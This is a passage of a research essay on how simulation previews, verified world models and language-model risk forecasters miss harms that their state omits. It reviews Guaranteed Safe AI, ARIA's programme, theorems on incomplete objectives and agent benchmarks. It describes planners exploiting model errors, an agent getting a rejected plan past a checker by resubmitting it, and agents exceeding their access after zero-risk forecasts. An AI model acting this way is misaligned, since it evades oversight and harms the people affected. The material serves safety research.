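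The argument still applies to the larger state, but to different pairs of plans. Suppose the agent saves fan power by opening a bypass around the air filter while keeping the airflow the same. Temperature, heating power and carbon dioxide do not change, but the room fills with dust from the street. An engineer can add dust to the state, and then noise, but each addition covers only a variable that somebody has identified, and no number of additions shows that the list is complete.

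### Bounds in place of predictions

The most serious objection is that it may be enough for safety to know that the harm cannot exceed some limit, without predicting the harm itself. Such a limit can cover things that nobody has modelled in detail.

In the room example, if the incoming air needs 1.92 kW, the fan must be delivering at least 80 L/s, because recovering heat can only raise the airflow that this power will warm. Twenty seated people therefore cannot push the carbon dioxide above 1,670 ppm under any plan with this preview. A manager with a limit of 2,000 ppm could approve both plans without knowing which was which. With a limit of 1,000 ppm, the same reasoning leads the manager to refuse both and lose the heat exchanger. In the notation above, the manager has replaced the average harm with the largest harm among all courses of events that share the simulated one. Approving a plan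 only when this worst case is acceptable never lets the harm through, but it can also reject harmless plans.

The bound exists because physics links the heating power to the airflow. Many harms have no such link. A plan that slowed the fan and also switched off the fire alarm would produce the same heat preview as plan B, so the worst case consistent with that preview is a room without an alarm. A manager who required the preview alone to rule this out would never approve any plan.

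### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases an approach to AI safety on bounds of this sort. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system's output satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. A preview usually shows one predicted course of events, or a sample of them, whereas a proof covers every course that the world model allows.

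World models can be written to allow more than will really happen. In a sound over-approximation, every real course of events has a counterpart in the model. For the meeting room, the engineer might state only that each person breathes out between 0 and 0.01 L/s of carbon dioxide, without estimating the actual rate. If the specification sets a limit of 1,500 ppm, plan A passes because the highest rate gives 1,420 ppm. A fan speed of 150 L/s fails because the highest rate gives 1,753 ppm, although the real level with 20 seated people would be about 1,090 ppm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour this way. The model lists things each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them.

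This deals well with uncertainty about a variable's value, even when nobody can predict it, but it does not yet deal with a variable that is missing from the model. Carbon dioxide is in this world model because an engineer put it there, and the limit is in the specification because somebody thought to write it.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are "relevant to the safety specification", but leaves the engineer to find out whether it does. If the specification mentions air quality and the model omits carbon dioxide, the model fails this requirement and the proof does not guarantee safety. If the specification omits air quality, the model meets the requirement without carbon dioxide, and the proof is valid even though the room becomes stuffy.

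One of their own examples shows how easily the first mistake happens. For an AI system that designs climate interventions, they list a specification that includes ecosystem health and a world model that consists of climate dynamics. The entry is only a few lines long, and a real project would surely add more, but the model as listed contains nothing that could be used to check ecosystem health.

They also rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. The levels are listed below, with a note on what each one means for omissions.

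| Level | World model | What happens to omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions sit in the training data | Nobody can inspect them |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A tester can query it but cannot read off its variables |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written | Testers can look for variables that the human models contain |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | Experts can read the whole list and ask what is missing |
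| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | All matter falls under the laws, but data about it may be missing |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No list to be incomplete, but very little to specify |

The meeting room's simulator would be at Level 3 if ventilation engineers had reviewed it. The argument does not apply to Level 5, which does not rely on any state. However, a Level 5 specification can guarantee little about outcomes, since there are possible worlds in which 10 L/s of air per person is not enough. It can require that the agent never send the fan a setting below 200 L/s.

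A Level 4 model can represent air, dust and vultures, since all consist of particles that obey physics, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physical laws alone are not enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells, which nobody can deduce from those laws and which must enter the model as data about its starting conditions. Similarly, a physically perfect model of a cow on diclofenac would contain no vultures unless somebody had placed them in it.

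They use a simple calculation to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of 0.1%, the bound is 99% for a ten-hour day and about 14% for a heating season of 2,000 hours. The calculation does not cover carbon dioxide in the sealed room. The model leaves that variable out and makes no mistake about the ones it represents, so ε can be zero while the gas builds up.

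As a further safeguard, they recommend monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a trusted backup if the observations stop matching the model. The monitor would detect an open window from the extra 1.44 kW on the heat meter. In the room whose windows do not open, the readings match the model, so the monitor does not switch to the backup.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This has some force for an AI system that intends harm, because it needs to predict its victims, but much less for side effects, because an agent can make a room stuffy without any model of the air in it. Their other reply is that every approach to safety rests on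 assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. But it makes explicit only the assumptions that someone wrote down. The heating simulator left out carbon dioxide without stating that as an assumption, though a reader could notice the omission by checking its one equation.

### The critics and the replies

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe control of artificial general intelligence, and that it will soon be technically feasible. Critics have mostly criticized this claim and Guaranteed Safe AI together.

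Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software would not fail because of its own bugs. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If those figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would lower its chance of failure from 50% to 40%. Even a flawless proof would not cover the thin air, the parachute or the electronics.

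His other main objection is scale. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body over years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. The data would be as hard to get as the computing power. A team at Google needed years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

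These figures count against exact simulation, but supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that they do not need it. They say a model is enough if it correctly keeps a quantity below a limit, even if it is imprecise about the actual value. To show that a virus cannot infect people, they would check whether any of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell, which means modelling a tiny patch of membrane. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, as expected of a conservative bound. A comment published with Dickson's essay adds that he attacks a stronger proposal than the real one, since Dalrymple and colleagues write of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a fair point about one passage, but elsewhere they propose to reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, which is close to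 what Dickson criticises.

The reply about cell surfaces succeeds against the objection from scale, though the bound leaves out other kinds of harm. For example, a virus that cannot enter human cells passes the test but may still destroy wheat.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comes closer to the question of omitted variables. Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used program for testing software against stated properties, does not oppose formal methods but objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. Biologists do not know what much of the human genome does, so nobody can write down all the ways a new sequence might interact with it. He says a world model has just "moved [the problem] around", because someone now has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people ask directly which dangers concern them and why each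 would or would not arise.

Over-approximation does not fully meet this objection, because an engineer has to know that a quantity exists to leave it open. One kind of conservatism, refusing anything that nobody has vouched for, works without that knowledge. Supporters describe a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a board of biosafety experts. A dangerous sequence that no one has imagined is not on the list, so the machine won't make it. The equivalent for the meeting room is a short list of fan and thermostat settings that the building has used for years without trouble. This list would exclude plan B, but it would also exclude plan A, so the approach gives up most of the reason for having an inventive planner and a simulator. Approved items can also cause unknown harms, as an approved painkiller did.

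Critics also complain that supporters cite narrow, well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI to show why it matters. Supporters largely concede the first point. They consider the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but they expect it to work for electricity grids, supply chains and software. The two sides mostly agree on this narrower claim, though they still disagree about how many such systems there are and how soon anyone will verify one.

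Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not with models of the physical world, and later evidence fits the first part of that forecast. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and its proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in one specialised programming language and 27% in another. These programs already had specifications, so the results are not evidence of whether AI can find the variables that a physical model lacks.

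### Where ARIA's programme stands

The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, was to be the largest public test of these ideas. David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. It began in 2024 with a plan to deploy advanced AI in safety-critical physical systems behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only verified outputs, but it has since changed direction.

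In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18m set aside for that work went to the tools themselves. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22m, out of a total of £59m, on eight projects that will test whether AI can help to prove production software and hardware secure. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

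In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027. Work on physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices is still planned for later, as the tools mature.

None of this shows that world models of physical systems failed, since ARIA gives the pace of AI as its reason and is letting the existing projects on physical applications finish. But the hard case, a proof about a physical system that holds up in use, has lost its main planned demonstration. Cybersecurity is an easier place to begin because engineers built the systems and can in principle list their parts. Even there, a list can be too short, as it was in the proofs that left out the processor's cache.

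Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. She wants tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An auditor can find a wrong line in a specification by reading it, but needs another source to notice that a line is missing. One of the programme's teams, which works on medicine supply, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes.

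## What a planner's search does to omitted variables

The manager who saw 1.92 kW on the screen could not tell plan A's heat exchanger from plan B's slow fan. The best guess about the air depended on how often the agent proposed each kind of plan. If the agent proposed plans at random, someone could estimate those odds from the range of plans available. But a planner searches for the plan with the best score, which changes the odds.

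### Why the search picks the slow fan

Suppose the agent scores each plan by its heating bill plus its purchase price. Plans A and B have the same heating bill, but Plan A's heat exchanger costs, say, £3,000, while slowing the fan in Plan B costs nothing. The simulator doesn't calculate air quality, so the harm from stale air counts as zero in the score. Plan B therefore always wins by £3,000, even if the agent knows nothing about the air and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

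A longer search makes this more likely. Suppose one in ten of the plans the agent can generate saves heat by slowing the fan, and these plans always score best because the simulation counts no penalty for slowing it. An agent that generates one plan and proposes it will propose a slow fan 10% of the time. If it generates ten plans independently and proposes the highest-scoring one, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With fifty plans, it is 99.5%.

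An agent that can choose any fan speed will go further than plan B. In the first meeting room, the heater only has to warm the outdoor air, so the best-scoring fan speed is zero, and the preview shows a comfortable room that needs no heating. With the fan off, 20 people will raise the carbon dioxide by about 1,800 ppm every hour if the room holds 200 m³ of air.

Stricter limits on the simulated variables can worsen the effects on omitted ones. Lowering the thermostat to 19 °C saved 0.68 kW without reducing ventilation. If the manager refuses anything below 21 °C but still wants that saving, the agent can achieve it by cutting the fan's airflow by 28 L/s, which raises the carbon dioxide from 920 to about 1,000 ppm.

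### Two theorems about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general problem of a robot whose objective leaves out some of what people value. People care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but the robot's objective covers only J of these, where J < L. All the attributes share a resource limit, so once the robot reaches it, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as the limit allows.

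Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score better. The theorem holds for any continuous objective that increases with each attribute it includes.

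The lowest value might be tolerable, so Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. It requires that, for any level of overall value, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of value, however low, the robot eventually brings people down to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute, with some technical assumptions, satisfy the compactness condition. The condition fails if both the total value and the resource limit are simple sums of the attributes, because moving a unit from one attribute to another then leaves people no worse off.

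Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

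The best allocation is 5 for each attribute, which uses the whole limit (4 × 25 = 100) and gives a total of 20. Suppose that the system starts with low revenue and engagement and that no attribute can fall below zero. The table follows the optimization, with numbers chosen to fit the limit.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
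| Start | 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best allocation | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimization helps, because revenue and engagement were too low. The final stage raises the objective by 1.1 but lowers the total by 4.4, so most of the damage comes from the last small gains in the objective. Someone who stopped the system early would have thought the objective was good.

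The loss in this example stops at about 30% because the attributes cannot fall below zero. An example with just revenue r and well-being w shows what Theorem 2 adds. The total value is r + w, and the limit is r² + w ≤ 100. If well-being cannot fall below zero, the system ends with revenue of 10 and a total value of 10. If well-being can fall to −300, revenue reaches 20 and the total value is −280.

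*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) also examines when maximizing a substitute for what people want does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that omit attributes, when an objective can mention every attribute and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective that rises with every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the content example, one of these states has a revenue of 10 and nothing else. The proof shows that such harmful objectives exist, but not how likely anyone is to end up with one. Still, adding carbon dioxide to the simulator will not protect the occupants if the agent's score gives it almost no weight.

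### From an incomplete objective to an incomplete simulator

A manager may tell the agent everything they want even when the simulator leaves some of it out. Suppose the manager has asked for fresh air, but the simulator doesn't model air quality. The agent can score plans only on what the simulator calculates, and a manager who relies on the preview can reject them only on the same basis. Both the score and the veto therefore depend only on represented variables, as the robot's objective does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. This part of their model carries over to simulation previews, and it is enough to make any harm the simulator omits count as zero.

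*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. A simulator without carbon dioxide ranks heating policies exactly as if the level stayed at 920 ppm whatever the fan did, so one can treat the omission as a wrong equation. The paper proves that for every reversal caused by a wrong simulator, some wrong objective causes the same reversal in the real world. The converse is false, because if the score depends only on the actions themselves, such as the price of the equipment a plan buys, no error in the simulator can change the ranking.

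The paper also proves that when the planner can vary its policy continuously, the simulator nearly always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The only exceptions are when the simulator's ranking of all policies matches the real one, or when all policies rank equally in the simulator or in reality. The reversal may be too small to matter, and the proof does not show that a planner will find it.

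Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of harm does not carry over to simulators, because they assume that every omitted attribute competes with the others for the same resources, and a heating simulator leaves out many things that have nothing to do with heat. Their robot does increase revenue, but a planner that uses a simulator may gain less than it predicts. When the agent halved the airflow to 100 L/s, the preview showed 2.4 kW, but the heater used 3.84 kW once the occupants opened a window, and the air was still worse than at full fan speed. The omission is also harder to fix in a simulator. The designers of the content system can add diversity to the objective once they can measure it, but the manager's engineers also have to model how the fan affects the air.

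An incomplete objective can also produce an incomplete simulator. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes learned models that predict only what the planner needs for its task, and warns that their state may omit facts that matter for safety. A model trained only to predict the heating bill could learn to ignore air quality even if its training data included carbon dioxide readings.

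### Planners that exploit errors in learned models

The best recent experiments concern planners that search with learned world models. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether a longer search gives a better plan. In one task, called Wall, an agent must move through a door from one room to another. The world model predicts what the agent will see after a sequence of actions. The planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, samples 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, Tian and colleagues reset the simulated environment that served as the real world and carried out the current plan in it.

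Across 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The model's predicted outcomes kept improving throughout. The planner solved 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%). A reviewer who saw only the model's forecast would have seen the agent reach its goal under both the early plan that worked and the later one that failed.

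The model's predicted score was also not a useful warning of failure. Tian and colleagues measured how well it separated failed plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Methods that look for unusual predictions did little better, reaching at most 0.63, because the search had selected plans whose predicted futures looked normal.

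On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The search then found plans with excessively large movements that seemed to end in the right place. The model had passed its usual validation. After they retrained it on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%, and its final success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

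Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 0% and 68% of the problems that the planner had already solved. This failure rate was 14% or more in seven combinations and 8% or less in the other six. Searching harder is therefore not always harmful, even with an imperfect model.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a planner trained against a fixed world model. When the robot's gripper missed the cube, the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. The researchers ran the trained planner, added its failures to the model's training data, and retrained both. In the harder version of the task, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. This repair requires executing the bad plans, which is acceptable when a robot misses a cube but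 not when a plan could do lasting damage.

Agents can exploit simulated people too. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained to help users simulated by a language model. When the simulated users' replies were more predictable, the agents earned higher rewards in training but became worse at the actual task.

However, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than one that only sampled many plans, although using the model's gradients to improve a plan directly might be expected to find its errors faster. All the planners compared predicted more reward than they received, by 2.05 to 2.19 when they planned 10 steps ahead. The researchers expected some optimism because of how they had trained the model's estimates of future reward. A purely gradient-based planner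 was the most optimistic over 20 and 30 steps.

These experiments show that a search can find and use a simulator's errors. However, the errors were mostly in things the models were supposed to predict, such as the agent's position, so Tian and colleagues could detect them by checking whether the agent had reached its goal. If the planner had reached the goal by damaging something that neither the model nor the test recorded, its success rate would not have revealed the damage.

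### When the search does less damage

The effect disappears if the candidate plans do not trade simulated variables against omitted ones. An agent that can change only the thermostat leaves the carbon dioxide at 920 ppm however long it searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged. Restricting what the agent can control is easier, but someone still has to work out which controls affect things outside the simulator.

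Searching less also helps. On Wall, stopping after 11 rounds would have kept the success rate at 56%, but the best stopping point differs between tasks, and finding it requires executing plans. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps the search close to the actions a robot's existing controller would choose, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses world models to judge proposals rather than to optimize actions freely, and reports better control with the same models. This suggests that a preview is more trustworthy when the planner produced a few plans without the simulator than when it used the simulator to search thousands.

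Cross and colleagues recommend a more formal limit, called a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction of plans instead of taking the best. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans and 10 of them switch off the fire alarm. A planner that picks at random from the 100 best will choose one of those 10 at most 10% of the time, even if they all score highest. In that case, a planner that always takes the best would choose one every time. But the quantilizer usually misses the best harmless plan, and a 10% chance of switching off the fire alarm may still be far too high.

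How much a search hurts also depends on how the simulator's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a score that equals the true goal plus a discrepancy, and proves that the effect of raising the score depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to discrepancies that are correlated with the goal. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, choosing plans with higher scores still improves the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent discrepancy has a variance of 1, about 80% of any extra score reflects a gain in the goal. In another case, where extreme discrepancies are common and go with poor outcomes, the goal falls towards zero as the score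 rises.

A simulator that is slightly wrong about every plan is safer to search than one that is accurate about most plans and far too optimistic about a few, though validation on typical plans can make the second one look better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common extreme discrepancies are in real applications.

Planning over a shorter period limits the damage from small errors, but not from omissions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead a planner can look before the simulator can seriously misrank two policies. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a misranking is serious if the simulator favors one policy by more than 1 unit of reward when the other is actually better by more than 1. If the simulator's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than 1%, the planner can safely look about 11 steps ahead, and with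 0.01% it can look 101 steps ahead. If the simulator holds carbon dioxide fixed and the plan changes it, the predicted state is certain to be wrong, and the guarantee against serious misranking covers only 2 steps.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot can make steady improvements if people regularly update its objective to cover the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the content example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when people should stop the robot or change its objective. The proof assumes that the robot does not waste resources and changes the world only a little between updates. Without the first assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

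It also assumes that people see all the attributes at each update, including those the objective leaves out. Suppose the agent in the meeting room slows the fan by 10 L/s a week. If the manager measures the air after each change, the carbon dioxide will pass 1,000 ppm in the third week, and the manager can stop the agent then. But a manager who looks only at the previews will see the heating power fall by 240 W each week and have no reason to stop the agent.

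## Previews made by language models and learned world models

The heating simulator omits carbon dioxide from every preview because its equation has no term for it. A language model has no such equation, and if the manager asks it what will happen under a plan to slow the fan to 80 L/s with 20 people in the room, it may well answer that the air will get stuffy, because its training data contains many texts that connect slow fans with stale air. It may instead answer only that the heating bill will fall.

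### A blind spot as a rate

The argument that a preview cannot reveal harm outside its state assumes that the plan affects the preview only through the simulated events. A language model takes the plan itself as input, so its forecasts for plan A, with the heat exchanger, and plan B, with the slow fan, can differ even though both plans use 1.92 kW. In this respect the model is like the ventilation engineer who rejects plan B after reading the fan speed.

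A weaker version of the argument still applies. Suppose an agent proposes the same plan, in the same words, for two buildings, and only one has windows that open. If nobody tells the language model which one, it has no basis for making different forecasts, and the manager can't use the forecasts to tell which building will have worse air.

If the model does have the relevant facts, what matters is how often it mentions the harm. Statisticians call the share of real cases that a test detects its recall. For a harm k,

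rₖ = P(forecast mentions k, given that the plan would cause k)

The heating simulator's recall for stale air is zero for every plan. A language model's recall can be anywhere from zero to one, and it may vary with the wording of the question, the kind of harm and the time before the harm appears. A model that warns of everything has a recall of one, so the reviewer also needs to know its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct.

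Two language models can have the same recall but differ in whether repeating a forecast helps. Suppose one model includes stale air in a random 60% of its forecasts for plans that cause it. If the manager requests three forecasts of the same plan, the chance that all three omit it is 0.4³, or about 6%. Another model always includes stale air when the plan says "slow the fan" and never when it says "set damper 3 to 40%", and 60% of the plans use the first wording. Its recall is also 60%, but repeating the forecast doesn't help with the second wording, because the model omits stale air every time, as a simulator with no air-quality variable would.

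When a model misses problems at random, an agent can get a rejected plan through by resubmitting it. If the first model checks each submission independently and the agent submits a slow-fan plan up to three times, the plan gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

### Recall of risky actions

Zhao and colleagues used recorded runs of AI agents in two environments to test how well seven language models predict risk. HarnessAudit has office-like digital tasks, such as publishing reports and filing forms, with rules about which tools and information the agent may use. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning a fan or pouring water from a kettle.

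The forecaster receives the run so far, the agent's proposed action and some safety rules. It predicts whether a particular action will be risky, which rules it will break, and why. That action may be the proposed one or a later one, up to the sixth in the digital work and the third in the household tasks. For example, an agent might read an internal report, draft a public summary, and then publish a version that contains personal details. Given only the first action, the forecaster should predict that the third will break a rule.

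Besides accuracy, precision and recall, the researchers measured how often the forecaster identified the right rule. Of all the actions that were risky or that the forecaster called risky, they calculated the share for which the predicted and actual violations had at least one rule in common. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and the forecaster flags five of them along with five harmless ones. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a forecaster that never warns of anything, and its recall and precision are both 50%. If it names a correct rule for four of the five risky actions it flagged, its score on the rule measure is 4 out of 15, or 27%. For a reviewer who wants to know what will go wrong, this measure is more useful than recall, which also counts warnings given for the wrong reason.

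Zhao and colleagues report these results only as plots, which show trends rather than exact rates. Several models were much worse at detecting risk and naming the rules when judging later actions than when judging the proposed one, although their accuracy stayed fairly steady. On the digital work, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was below its starting value for every later action, whichever rules it received and whether it predicted the later action directly or simulated the steps in between. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly stable recall when it predicted directly, and some curves for the household tasks recovered at the third action.

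Part of this decline arises because the forecaster has to guess what the agent will do next before it can judge the risk, whereas a reviewer of a complete plan already has the later actions. The decline may therefore exaggerate the problem for previews of whole plans. The test also labels each action by whether that action breaks a rule, so it doesn't measure whether a forecaster can foresee damage that builds up after a permitted action, as stale air does for hours after the fan slows down.

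The researchers also varied the rules given to the forecaster. It received the full rules for the task, rules extracted from a training sample, or, for the household tasks only, general safety guidance. In their illustration, the general guidance is to check that objects are stable, whereas the full rule specifies the object and where it may stand. The benchmark applied the full rules in every case.

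High accuracy often went with weak recall, particularly in the household tasks when the forecaster had only the extracted rules or the general guidance. Full rules could improve recall and the identification of the broken rule, though the size and even the order of the differences depended on the model. A forecaster that is able to mention any harm may therefore still fail to mention one without a prompt. The general guidance comes closest to testing a harm that nobody listed, because the forecaster has to detect violations of rules it has not seen. But somebody did write those rules, and the guidance covers the same subject, household safety, so I expect recall to be lower for a harm that neither the rules nor the guidance hint at.

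### Three ways to use a forecast

Detecting a risk prevents harm only if someone acts on the warning. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran agents in three settings. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask a forecaster about an action and could ignore the answer. In the third, a program checked the forecast before each action and blocked the action if it was too risky. The agent then had to propose another action, which the program also checked. The same language model usually served as both agent and forecaster.

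The table shows the results for the digital work. Each cell gives a score for following the rules, then a score for completing the task, both out of 100.

| Agent's model | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Enforced forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
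| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Enforced forecasts improved rule-keeping for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but task completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.7 points for GPT-5.6-Terra. Optional forecasts had no consistent effect.

In the household tasks, the main safety measure is the share of tasks the agent completed with all safety checks confirmed. Without forecasts, this share was 20% to 28%, although the agents completed 78% to 99% of the tasks overall. Enforced forecasts raised the safety measure from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash, and changed it by at most 1.5 points for the other two models.

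Some of these differences are probably chance. Without forecasts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for rule-keeping in the baselines of three comparisons, so a gain of 2.7 points for Gemini-3.7-Flash means little. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the forecaster in the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 5.5 points lower when the forecaster was available. Either having the tool available changed its behaviour, or the scores vary by that much between runs. The gains of 8 and 10 points from enforcement in the digital work are more convincing.

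Enforcement increases the use of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Average use per task rose from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000 on the digital tasks, a factor of 6.31, and by a factor of 3.15 on the household tasks. It rises because every check sends the history and rules to the forecaster again, and every blocked action leads to another proposal and another check.

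### Forecasts that agents ignore or misuse

When forecasts were optional, agents in the digital tasks consulted them in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88% to 95% of these consultations, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%. In the household tasks, no model consulted forecasts in more than 16% of runs.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found that agents often did not use simulations available to them. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on grid puzzles, navigation and robot-arm tasks, and let the agents try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. The share of tasks in which an agent used the copy ranged from 7% for the smallest Qwen model to nearly 100% for one of the Llama models, with GPT-5 at 21%. On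 questions about images, where a video generator supplied the simulation, GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it on more than 10% of questions.

Access to the copy raised the average success rate by 1 to 2 points for the two GPT-5 models, left it unchanged for the smallest Qwen model, and lowered it by 4 to 8 points for the other six. Success fell further when the researchers required the agents to simulate. Agents that simulated more often in a task were also less likely to succeed, though this may be partly because they simulated more when already in trouble. The copy was exact, so wrong predictions cannot explain the poor results. Qian and colleagues attribute them to how agents choose what to simulate and how they use the results. Some agents repeated the same simulations without making progress, and others simulated only the action they already favoured, which could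 confirm a mistaken belief. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify these causes, so the classification is less reliable than the success rates.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their digital tasks. One agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it, because filing could not be undone. The forecast gave a risk of zero and included a statement that the agent had not exceeded its access. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. Two other agents also treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to take an action they had already prepared. This may be why optional forecasts lowered Qwen3.5-27B's rule-keeping, by 3.4 points with its own forecasts, 5.9 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash's and 4.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

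A program that enforces forecasts can fail too. In one household task, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The forecaster blocked this and advised the agent to switch the strip off. The simulated strip had no switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The hazard had not changed, and the forecaster noted that the strip was still live, but this time it rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The program allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

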